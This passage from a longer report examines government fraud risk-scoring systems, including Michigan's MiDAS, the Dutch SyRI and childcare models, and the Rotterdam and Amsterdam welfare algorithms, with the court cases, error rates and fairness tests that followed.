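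The court declared the legislation non-binding because it violated Article 8, as Dommering (2020) records in *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*. The state did not appeal.

This judgment goes further for flagged citizens than the other rulings. The court found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even though it did not stop anybody's benefit. Whether a score can also count as a decision under European data protection law is a separate question. The ruling came three months after the Benefits service stopped running its own model.

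### Publishing, proving or stopping

The courts responded to similar problems in very different ways.

| Case | Who could open the model | What the court did | What remained secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | SAS | Allowed a trial over the dismissal policy | SAS's method |
| Nitrogen permits | The government and its institutes | Ordered ministers to publish the basis of the programme and repair its defects | Nothing on which the permits depended |
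| Property valuations | Not always the tax authority itself | Required the authority to make a contested valuation open to checking | Whatever owners did not contest |
| SyRI | The state | Declared the legislation non-binding | The model |

Publication is the only one of these remedies that improves the model as well as the procedure, because outsiders can find mistakes and the authority can correct them. But it mainly helps those with time and expert advice, such as the Peel foundation. A parent with one disputed payment is unlikely to read a technical report, even one on a government website.

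A rule about proof would be more useful to her. R.J. Koopman, an advocate general at the Parket bij de Hoge Raad, the office that advises the Dutch Supreme Court, wrote an opinion on what a judge should do when an authority can only answer "computer says no". He suggests that the judge can restore the balance by shifting the burden of proof or giving the authority's evidence less weight. A homeowner then does not have to understand the valuation model. The municipality has to convince the judge that the value is right, and it may lose if it cannot explain the model. This works only for someone who already has a decision to contest.

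Stopping a system protects everyone at once, including people who do not know it has scored them. But a Houston teacher with a wrong score never got it corrected, and a resident with a SyRI report did not learn from the judgment what had caused the report.

Judges in Houston and The Hague were willing to let the lack of an explanation count against the authorities. Authorities therefore have a strong reason to demand more openness from suppliers when they sign a contract, because they could lose the use of a system they have paid for. Suppliers face less pressure. SAS lost a customer but was not a defendant, unlike the companies sued for damages over Michigan's unemployment system.

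### Does disclosure help people cheat?

The Dutch state defended SyRI's secrecy by arguing that people who know the indicators can avoid them. The Ministry of Finance made the same argument about the childcare model. For example, if an agency treats low water use as a sign that nobody lives at an address, a fraudster who finds out can leave a tap running. The agency then loses a useful clue, while honest people who use little water still attract attention.

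The argument does not fit every model. SAS had commercial reasons for its secrecy, and the district wanted teachers to raise their scores. A teacher could drill her students for the test without seeing the source code. If a farmer finds that a different barn would lower the emissions AERIUS calculates for him and then builds it, he has done what the government wants, provided the calculation is realistic. If he only claims to have built it, an inspector can check.

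Evasion is a problem when an indicator is easy to change and only loosely connected to fraud. Many indicators in the childcare model were not easy to change. A parent could not become a Dutch citizen or find a partner just to lower her risk score, and would be unlikely to move her son to another nursery for that reason. Citizenship and family situation may also be discriminatory indicators, so secrecy is hardest to justify for some of the information that most needs public scrutiny.

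An authority can also publish the list of indicators and keep the weights and thresholds confidential while the model is in use. Parliament and citizens can then object if nationality is on the list. When the authority retires the model, it could publish the weights and thresholds too, unless the successor works in the same way.

The state could have looked for a way to show the judges in the SyRI case the model in confidence, or let an independent expert test it, so the fear of evasion does not explain why they received nothing they could verify. Either option would have been much better than asking the court to take the state's word, but the flagged person still could not have responded to evidence she had not seen. Judges may also not know what to ask an expert, because they need one when they lack the knowledge to assess the model. Koopman quotes the president of the Supreme Court, De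 Groot, who has called this the "knowledge paradox".

Partial access may not be enough. The expert in Houston saw much more than the teachers did and still could not reproduce a score. An independent examiner would need the complete code, the data, the rules for processing the data, and enough time to run the model.

An authority that wants to keep an indicator secret should at least have to explain to a court how people could exploit it. The state applied its general fear of manipulation to the entire SyRI model, including any indicators that nobody could manipulate. Even where the fear is justified, the flagged person should not bear the whole burden of secrecy. Keeping the reason for a quick check confidential may be acceptable if her payments continue in the meantime, but it is much harder to defend if she has to wait months for money she is entitled to.

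## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and its suppliers in court

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide that people had committed fraud. MiDAS could take a case from first suspicion to penalty without an official looking at it. The Dutch risk model, by contrast, only chose which applications a reviewer would check. People Michigan had accused later sued the state, its officials and the companies that helped build the system.

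### From a wage record to a penalty

Most of what follows comes from two opinions in one of those lawsuits. David Lawson, a federal trial judge in the Eastern District of Michigan, wrote *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* in 2021. Alice Batchelder, a judge on the Sixth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lawson's court, described MiDAS step by step in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

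A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found that somebody had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. People claimed benefits by the week, but MiDAS had quarterly wage totals, so it spread the wages evenly over 13 weeks. In Batchelder's example, a woman receives benefits in January and then earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS averages her wages to $100 a week for the whole quarter, which makes her appear to have hidden wages in January even though her claim and her employer's figure are both correct.

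MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information, but answering "no" had no effect. The outcome depended on her answer to a second question, about why she had believed she was entitled to benefits.

| Response to the second question | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
| She needed the money | Recorded fraud |
| Somebody else had filed her claim or reported for her | Recorded fraud |
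| No reply within ten days | Recorded fraud |
| She had misunderstood the form, reported net instead of gross pay, not yet been paid, or thought her employer had reported her earnings | Recorded a mistake and demanded the benefits back |
| "Other" | Took the case out of the automatic process |

None of the options let her say that she had met the conditions for benefits. She could write an explanation underneath, but it had no effect unless she had also chosen "other". The ten days included the time the form spent in the post. According to the US Department of Labor, most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from missing replies.

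After finding fraud, MiDAS sent the claimant three letters in separate envelopes, none of which referred to the others. They contained the accusation of fraud, the reason the agency thought it had overpaid her, and the amount she owed. The penalty was four times the benefits, and interest was 1 per cent a month. Batchelder calculated that a person who had received $400 four years earlier would owe $3,232. If the claimant did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final and the agency could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

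MiDAS searched up to six years back, so many people had stopped claiming long before it tried to contact them. It wrote to the old postal addresses in its database, or sent an email asking people to check an online account they no longer used. Patti Cahoo found a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Michelle Davison learned of her debt when the agency took her federal tax refund, about 18 months after the fraud finding.

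Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a fault in importing data. Because of this fault, MiDAS often issued fraud accusations without all the necessary information.

### What staff could tell a claimant

Agency staff had written the questions and rules in advance, and other staff collected the money afterwards. In a fully automatic case, nobody in between judged whether the claimant had meant to deceive.

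Debra Singleton's collection unit phoned people about their debts and arranged payment plans, but she had no power to stop a collection. If a caller asked about a fraud finding, her staff told the caller to hang up and ring customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. State auditors found that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls to the number on the fraud letters unanswered. When someone accused of fraud went bankrupt, another unit assembled the file for the state's lawyers without checking whether the finding was right. That unit's manager, Doris Mitchell, did not know that a computer had been making fraud findings.

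The questionnaire contained a general warning about penalties for false statements but gave no reason for suspecting the recipient. In an April 2016 audit quoted by the Eastern District of Michigan, the state auditor general told the agency to give claimants the facts and reasoning behind such suspicions. The consulting firm CSG had similarly recommended that the form include a title that mentioned fraud, a statement that the employer had supplied evidence of an overpayment, and the amount at stake. The agency did not make these changes.

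An appeal to an administrative judge did not necessarily produce an explanation. According to Batchelder, the claimant arrived without any information from the agency, because MiDAS was not accessible at the hearing and there were no paper copies. *When I Got Laid Off, I Applied for Unemployment Benefits* (Gerdes, Gray and colleagues, 2016), a paper for bankruptcy lawyers, describes a hearing in which the judge complained that the agency had not identified the false statement it accused a man of making. An appeals commission reversed the decision because the judge had exceeded his or her authority. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge by April 2015, citing a graph in an earlier state audit.

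Having an official handle the case did not guarantee an explanation. Gerdes and colleagues also quote a bankruptcy judge who reviewed a fraud finding made by an agency examiner. The agency had not identified the examiner, and the examiner did not testify. The judge could not tell whether the examiner had considered the claimant's answers.

### What the error rates measure

Agency director Sharon Moffett-Massey switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. The next month the Department of Labor warned her that a computer may not make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no rule against it. In February 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made the change binding in a settlement, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined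 fraud cases* (2017).

By then the agency had begun to re-examine old cases. It started with 22,427 automatic findings and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). After pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, it reviewed the rest, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

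| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The famous 93 per cent figure was often credited to the wrong source. In 2019 the appeals court attributed it to the state auditor general, but Lawson later noted that the claimants' lawyers had never obtained such an audit report and had taken the number from news articles. The figure came from the agency's own review, which makes it more credible as an admission, but the review covered only part of the automatic findings. If the 22,427 cases reviewed are included in the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the others.

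The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the table does not establish that they cut the error rate in half. A claimant who never replied usually got an automatic finding, while one who chose "other" left the automatic process. Investigators may therefore have had better information and a different mix of claimants. The review also excluded 4,955 fraud cases settled on appeal, where claimants had had a chance to present more facts.

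The standard for finding fraud had also changed. In May 2017, partway through reviewing the cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages, which the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, and employers often did not cooperate. Some of these claimants may therefore have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

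According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had still received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered greatly to them because the fourfold penalty did not apply to honest mistakes.

Even with these reservations, the figures show that adding an investigator was not enough, since the agency reversed almost 10,000 findings that had gone to one. Staff could not correct the averaging error if they used the same averages as the program. In another 15 per cent of the reversals published in May, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, it already had relevant information that had arrived after the original decision. A telephone call or a longer deadline might have prevented many of these mistakes, whether staff or the program made the decision.

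In total the agency reversed about 70 per cent of the findings and promised $20.8 million in refunds. Michigan also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

The agency paid part of the refunds from a fund that held penalties and interest it had collected. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the Michigan small business association SBAM, reports that this fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, partly because of MiDAS.

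### Bauserman and damages from the state

A refund does not compensate people for bankruptcy or for years of being treated as fraudsters. Federal civil rights law lets people claim damages from officials, but not from a state. In 2015 Grant Bauserman and other claimants therefore sued the agency in a Michigan court under the state's constitution. They argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, the same principle the Houston teachers relied on.

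The parties spent years disputing when the claimants' six-month deadline for giving notice of their lawsuit began. The agency wanted to count from the fraud letters, and the claimants from the day the agency took their money, since many had not known about the letters. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court agreed with the claimants. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals, this meant that Bauserman and Teddy Broe had sued in time but Karl Williams had not.

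The agency then argued that the constitution gave the workers no right to damages. In July 2022 the court rejected this argument by four votes to three, in a case that affected about 40,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* explains that people can claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The state's usual immunity from lawsuits is no defence against such claims.

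Three months later, Attorney General Dana Nessel announced that the state would settle for $20 million, slightly less than the refunds promised in 2017. The claimants did not have to prove which employee had caused their losses, because they had sued the agency as a whole. Because the case settled, no trial examined who within the agency had been responsible.

### Cahoo and the question of who was at fault

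In 2017, Cahoo and others tried to establish individual responsibility by filing a federal lawsuit against nineteen agency employees and three contractors: CSG, FAST and SAS (the company behind the Houston teacher scores). They asked to sue on behalf of everyone in their position, but Lawson refused in 2020, partly because he would have had to determine person by person who had received the agency's notices. By his 2021 ruling, SAS was no longer a defendant and only five employees remained.

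Clay Tierney, the employee who apparently had the most responsibility for the project, had already left the case. The claimants' complaint named him as project manager but alleged no specific act by him. Outsiders seldom know who did what inside an agency until they can demand its documents and question its staff, but they need some of that information to reach that stage.

The remaining defendants blamed one another or cited the limits of their own jobs. Lawson dismissed the claims against Singleton, Mitchell and a third manager, Shemin Blundell, because he found no evidence that they had helped create the unfair procedure. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy group, said he had repeatedly advised against the rules that led to automatic fraud findings. Lawson accepted that Geskey could not be liable for rules he had opposed. But Geskey had helped approve the forms, and he admitted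 that he had not checked whether some of them were legally sufficient.

Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014, six months after MiDAS started. Lawson did not hold her responsible for the automatic findings, since she had inherited them and later stopped them. But the questionnaires and fraud notices carried her name as the person authorising them, and there was evidence that she had left the rules in place despite Geskey's advice. Lawson decided a jury should hear the claims against both of them.

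The contractors blamed the agency. CSG argued that it had no control over the agency's decisions. CSG had helped write the specifications, which required the system to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It had also recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. Lawson replied that the agency had hired CSG for its expertise, so it was foreseeable that officials would follow its advice.

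FAST had built MiDAS by adapting its own standard software. FAST argued that a computer program is not a person who can violate anyone's rights, and that the company had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson quoted the appeals court's earlier answer that "MiDAS did not create itself". He also noted that FAST had promised in its contract to provide letter templates that complied with the law. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the wording. Lawson found FAST's argument more persuasive than CSG's, because FAST may have had little control over policy, but he left the question to a jury.

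The companies also argued that Cahoo and two other claimants could not pursue their lawsuit because they had gone bankrupt without listing it as a possible asset. Lawson let them continue, although Cahoo and one of the others first had to settle the matter with their bankruptcy trustees.

In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ended the case against Geskey and Moffett-Massey by two votes to one. Qualified immunity protects American officials from damages unless they violate a right that earlier law had clearly established. The majority reasoned that the agency had sent the four remaining claimants notices and allowed appeals, and had taken their property only months or years later. In the majority's view, no earlier ruling made it clear that such a procedure was unlawful.

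Batchelder objected that the harm occurred when MiDAS found claimants guilty, because they were entitled to a fair chance to respond first. Her argument is convincing for people who never received the letters, because they could not use a right of appeal they did not know about. The majority answered more narrowly that nobody had shown that Geskey or Moffett-Massey was responsible for how the agency delivered its mail. The two officials therefore did not have to answer for whether anyone received the notices, although they might have had to answer for the text.

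The majority agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend and that it made no sense to let a program judge a person's intentions, but said it would have decided the same way if employees had carried out every step. Because the law was unclear, qualified immunity protected the officials whether or not they had acted wisely.

Private companies do not have that protection. After the ruling, only FAST and CSG still faced the claims, although the agency had the final say over the system. The claimants dropped the case in January 2024, according to *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024). No jury decided whether a supplier is liable for building what an authority asked for.

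The officials faced some consequences. The state moved Moffett-Massey to "special projects" in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported. But Michelle Beebe, who took over unemployment insurance that year, said she wanted to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit".

### MiDAS after the automatic findings

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency kept using MiDAS after 2015, with staff making the fraud findings. In December 2023 state auditors reported that the agency had set penalties too low in about half of the cases and might have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors said the agency had not programmed the software correctly. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the agency blamed an "antiquated" system from former governor Rick Snyder's time and promised a replacement,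 planned for 2024.

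## The Rotterdam and Amsterdam welfare models opened to inspection

In the SyRI case, the judges could not tell how the model worked because the state would not show it to them. Two Dutch cities have since let journalists inspect their welfare models. Rotterdam used its model to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. Amsterdam tested one, called Smart Check, on people applying for welfare. The journalists could compare what each city said about its model with what the model did.

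### How journalists tested the Rotterdam model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build. The model gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city called in about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent nearly two years trying to obtain a welfare risk-scoring model. It contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam handed over the code, the list of inputs and eventually the finished model. For privacy reasons the city withheld the training data, which covered 12,707 people it had already investigated, and sent charts instead. The journalists found that the file with the charts also contained the training data itself, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked them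 to delete the data. They decided to keep it until publication because they believed the analysis was in the public interest.

The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine questions about a person, in which each answer determines the next question. The last answer gives the person a value, and the model combines all 500 values into the score. A woman and a man may get different questions, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. An analyst could read the points for each indicator from the national childcare model's scorecard, but nobody could do that with this model.

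To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They did the same for the other inputs, 315 in all. They counted a score as high if it would have been among the top 10 per cent of scores in the original data, the same cut-off the city used.

| Groups compared | How much more often the first group scored high |
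|---|---:|
| Women and men, otherwise identical | 1.25 times |
| People with poor and good Dutch, otherwise identical | 2.2 times |
| People with and without money problems | More than 2 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

Age had the most influence, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, so the scores of the youngest recipients depended on very few examples.

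These results show how people were scored, but the journalists could not check whether women or people with poor Dutch really made more mistakes, because the city would not reveal which people in the data had broken a rule. Their method also created some unlikely people, such as people over 60 with young children. They repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

### How a caseworker's note could return as a score

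Caseworkers' assessments supplied 54 of the 315 inputs. They covered traits such as a person's appearance or ability to persuade others, and came partly from the system the city used to help people find work. WIRED, which worked with Lighthouse, reported in an article republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) that, for one comment field, the model registered only whether the caseworker had written anything. "Shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" both became a 1. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.

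The article follows Yusef, a fictional Iraqi teacher who has moved to Rotterdam. The journalists began with a typical 30-year-old man born in the city and changed his details step by step. On their list of 30,000 people, those above position 27,000 risked an investigation.

| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typical man born in Rotterdam | – | 16,815 |
| Is a migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
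| Shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| Has a caseworker who doubts he will find a job in Rotterdam | 3,290 | 28,746 |

The caseworker's doubt moves Yusef past 27,000. That doubt was not evidence of fraud, though it may have been sincere and useful for planning his job search. Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers often expected people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement to take longer to find a job. Yusef's poor Dutch could therefore count against him twice, once directly and once through the caseworker's estimate. Caseworkers also wrote fewer comments about people with poor Dutch, and for someone like Yusef, an empty comment field raised the score slightly.

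The positions are approximate because the city supplied only the average and spread of its real scores, and the journalists simulated the list from those. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes.

### What Rotterdam's officials knew

Income consultants, the officials who re-examined the people on the list, did not know how the city had selected each person, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023). Their review was therefore blind, like the one at the Benefits service. The city also selected people at random or by theme, and consultants had to treat everyone the same. They could not have told Yusef that a colleague's doubt about his job prospects had contributed to his selection.

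The city executive insisted in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023) that a re-examination was a periodic conversation and "not a fraud investigation". People who had been re-examined describe it differently in the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a WIRED article. A mother of three brought the wrong bank statements and refused to log in to her account in front of two investigators. They suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later. Pepita Ceelie, whom the model had selected, had to explain why her brother sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The city took more than five months to close her case and found nothing wrong.

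A man the article calls Oran fought an accusation of fraud from 2018 to 2021 and won, but without learning why the city had picked him. He requested his data and waited five months. The city had selected him in a check on single men, not through the model, but his score was still in the top 15 per cent, partly because of his postcode, his history of depression and social workers' assessments.

Oran's data and the journalists' tests contradict the city's public description of the model. In *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the Municipality of Rotterdam wrote that the model did not process information that could directly lead to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". But age was the most important input, and Oran's history of depression had raised his score. Readers of the register could not have checked the city's claim without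 access to the model and his file.

The inspection also helps to settle how well the model worked. AI researcher Margaret Mitchell looked at its performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing", but the city had written in its impact assessment that checks based on the model led it to stop or recover benefits more often than random checks did. Both were partly right. Random checks found something wrong in about 21 per cent of cases, and an internal evaluation rated the model 50 per cent better than random selection. If that means it found problems one and a half times as often, about 32 of every 100 people it selected had broken a rule, often by mistake, and 68 had not.

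The consultants answered for their decisions about benefits, but it was much less clear who answered for the ranking. *Gekleurde technologie* (2021), a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms. It also found that nobody could trace how officials had settled the ethical questions about the welfare model, and that citizens could not properly see what part the model had played in their selection. The city stopped using the model later that year. For a planned replacement, it assigned responsibility: a director owned the process, the head of the data science team answered for training the model, and the mayor and aldermen were legally responsible for the data.

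### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people at home. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review.

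Smart Check used only 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnic origin. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that calculates each input's contribution separately and adds up the results. Staff could therefore see which data had led to a flag, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*.

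In a simplified example with invented numbers, an applicant scores 0.60 and the threshold for a flag is 0.56. The reviewer sees that her number of addresses added 0.08 and asks about it. The applicant explains that one address is a registration error. Without that error she would have scored 0.52, and the city would not have flagged her. A consultant in Rotterdam could not have had this conversation. The reviewer still would not know whether it was right to treat several addresses as suspicious. Seeing the reason for a score also does not guarantee a better decision, as researchers have tested in experiments.

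Smart Check learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Caseworkers' past opinions could therefore influence new scores in Amsterdam too, although the model did not use their notes as inputs.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

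Project manager Paul de Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. Its distrust was probably not unusual among welfare recipients. The Max Planck Society's research summary *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers reward them for a realistic guess. Officials who have never needed welfare may make the same mistake.

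### One model and several measures of fairness

Amsterdam tested whether the model treated groups equally, which can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the model's first version for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. In these results, a flag is wrong if experts saw no need to investigate the application.

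| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. The city decided to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

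Making the groups equal on that measure does not make them equal on the others. The figures imply that about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants in the test had nothing to investigate, compared with 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, it would have flagged 28 per cent of those who were Dutch and 37 per cent of those who were not. This conflict arises whenever groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, and better programming cannot remove it.

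The first version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. In response, the data scientists changed the weights of the training examples. For applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse for applications with nothing to investigate. In a new test, this almost closed the gap. Lighthouse found that it also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked.

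Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about a similar problem. A model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. The city could have tested more combinations, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable results.

Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which authorities rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

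### Why the city stopped the pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened these applications. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

The number of investigations went up instead of down, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. Lighthouse suspects the threshold was too low. More than half of the training examples had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

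The bias had reversed, which made it harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Some of this may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women, 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men would produce a gap of that size.

De Koning's team wanted about one more year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

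Stopping was reasonable even if the bias was partly due to chance, because the model had not delivered the benefits meant to justify it. But the city went back to screening by caseworkers, whose bias it had also measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that going back was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

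### Who would have answered for a wrong flag in Amsterdam

Amsterdam divided the work on a flagged application among three officials. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam, an enforcement officer first checked whether the application really needed investigation, a colleague then investigated it and gave advice, and an employee of another department decided whether to pay. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

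The enforcement officer who confirmed a flag could see the reasons for it and could have dropped the case, so this officer is easier to hold to account than a reviewer in Rotterdam, who knew nothing about the selection. But the officer had not chosen the threshold or the weights. If the model flagged too many women, no single officer would have noticed from their own cases, but the data scientists could detect the pattern and the alderman could stop the model.

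The alderman answered to the city council, but only after the pilot. Council members had first heard of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was originally due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote.

If the city had investigated an applicant needlessly and then paid her, she would have had little to challenge, because the final decision was in her favour. She could have learned why the model flagged her, which closes much of the explanation gap, but she would still have gone through the delay and perhaps a home visit.

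### Testing a model for discrimination

Tests like Amsterdam's require sensitive data, because a city that does not know where applicants come from cannot tell whether its model disadvantages migrants. Leaving such data out of the model makes discrimination less direct but does not prevent it.

Rotterdam faced this problem when it designed a replacement model. It wanted to train the model only on randomly selected people, so that earlier suspicions would not influence the results. It would drop any input that had a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic such as gender or origin. The people the model selected would also have to resemble welfare recipients as a whole, so if 40 per cent of recipients were women, 40 per cent of those selected should be too.

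To test for origin, the city planned to take people's country of origin, their parents' countries of birth and their former nationalities from the population register. Only one data scientist would have access, and the data would not go into the model. Gemeente Rotterdam wrote that it would destroy the data after use.

The plan is uncomfortable after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Benefits service used nationality to look for fraud. Yet the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which fined the minister for that, said in 2026 that the tax administration may in exceptional cases use sensitive data to test for discrimination. The two positions are consistent, because such a test can protect the people whose data it uses. But the data must stay out of reach of reviewers and fraud investigators, and the tax administration has a poor record of restricting access to data.

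A test also achieves little unless somebody has to act on the result. The code of Rotterdam's old model contained a check for over-represented groups, but the city never ran it. The city did run similar tests and found that the model selected some groups too often. It removed some inputs but kept using the model until 2021. It was stricter with the replacement, which it stopped developing because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills were related to origin.

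Outsiders can sometimes test a model without seeing the sensitive records. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them only the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A regulator with access to the records could have checked the figures.

### Should governments ban risk profiling?

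In June 2026, Amnesty International proposed banning risk profiling systems in policing, migration and social security. According to its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, the ban would apply "even when humans make the final decisions" and would cover simple rules as well as trained models. Until the ban becomes law, Amnesty wants authorities to stop using, developing and selling these systems.

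Amnesty argues that no data can measure what these models are supposed to predict. The Rotterdam case supports this, because the training data put honest mistakes and deliberate fraud under the same label. Amnesty also argues that technical corrections cannot remove inequalities that come from society. The Amsterdam case is weaker evidence for this second argument, because the bias reversed after the correction and nobody has established why.

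Defenders reply that authorities have to choose whom to check somehow. Rotterdam says it cannot regularly interview all its welfare recipients, and that the highest Dutch court for welfare cases allows cities to focus checks on groups where they are more likely to help, provided the cities do not discriminate. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked the reporters in Amsterdam why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

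Random checks would also burden more people who had done nothing wrong. As a rough estimate from the Rotterdam figures, if the model found problems in 315 of every 1,000 cases, the city would need 1,500 random checks to find as many, and would call in 500 more such people. But random checks would spread the burden over all recipients, while the model concentrated it on groups such as migrant mothers. Amnesty International rejects the comparison because it does not accept scarce resources as a justification for profiling. Those who do accept it should still demand a substantial gain. Rotterdam required only that its new model be at least 1 per cent more effective than random selection.

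A commission convened by the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit took an intermediate position in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), which would allow profiling under strict conditions. The commission rejected Rotterdam's type of model because it was too complex to explain, and ruled out inputs such as postcode, gender, low literacy and visits to a psychologist. It accepted missed appointments and age as inputs, although Amsterdam had removed age. It also wanted cities to keep random checks, for the same reason as the Ministry of Finance in the childcare case.

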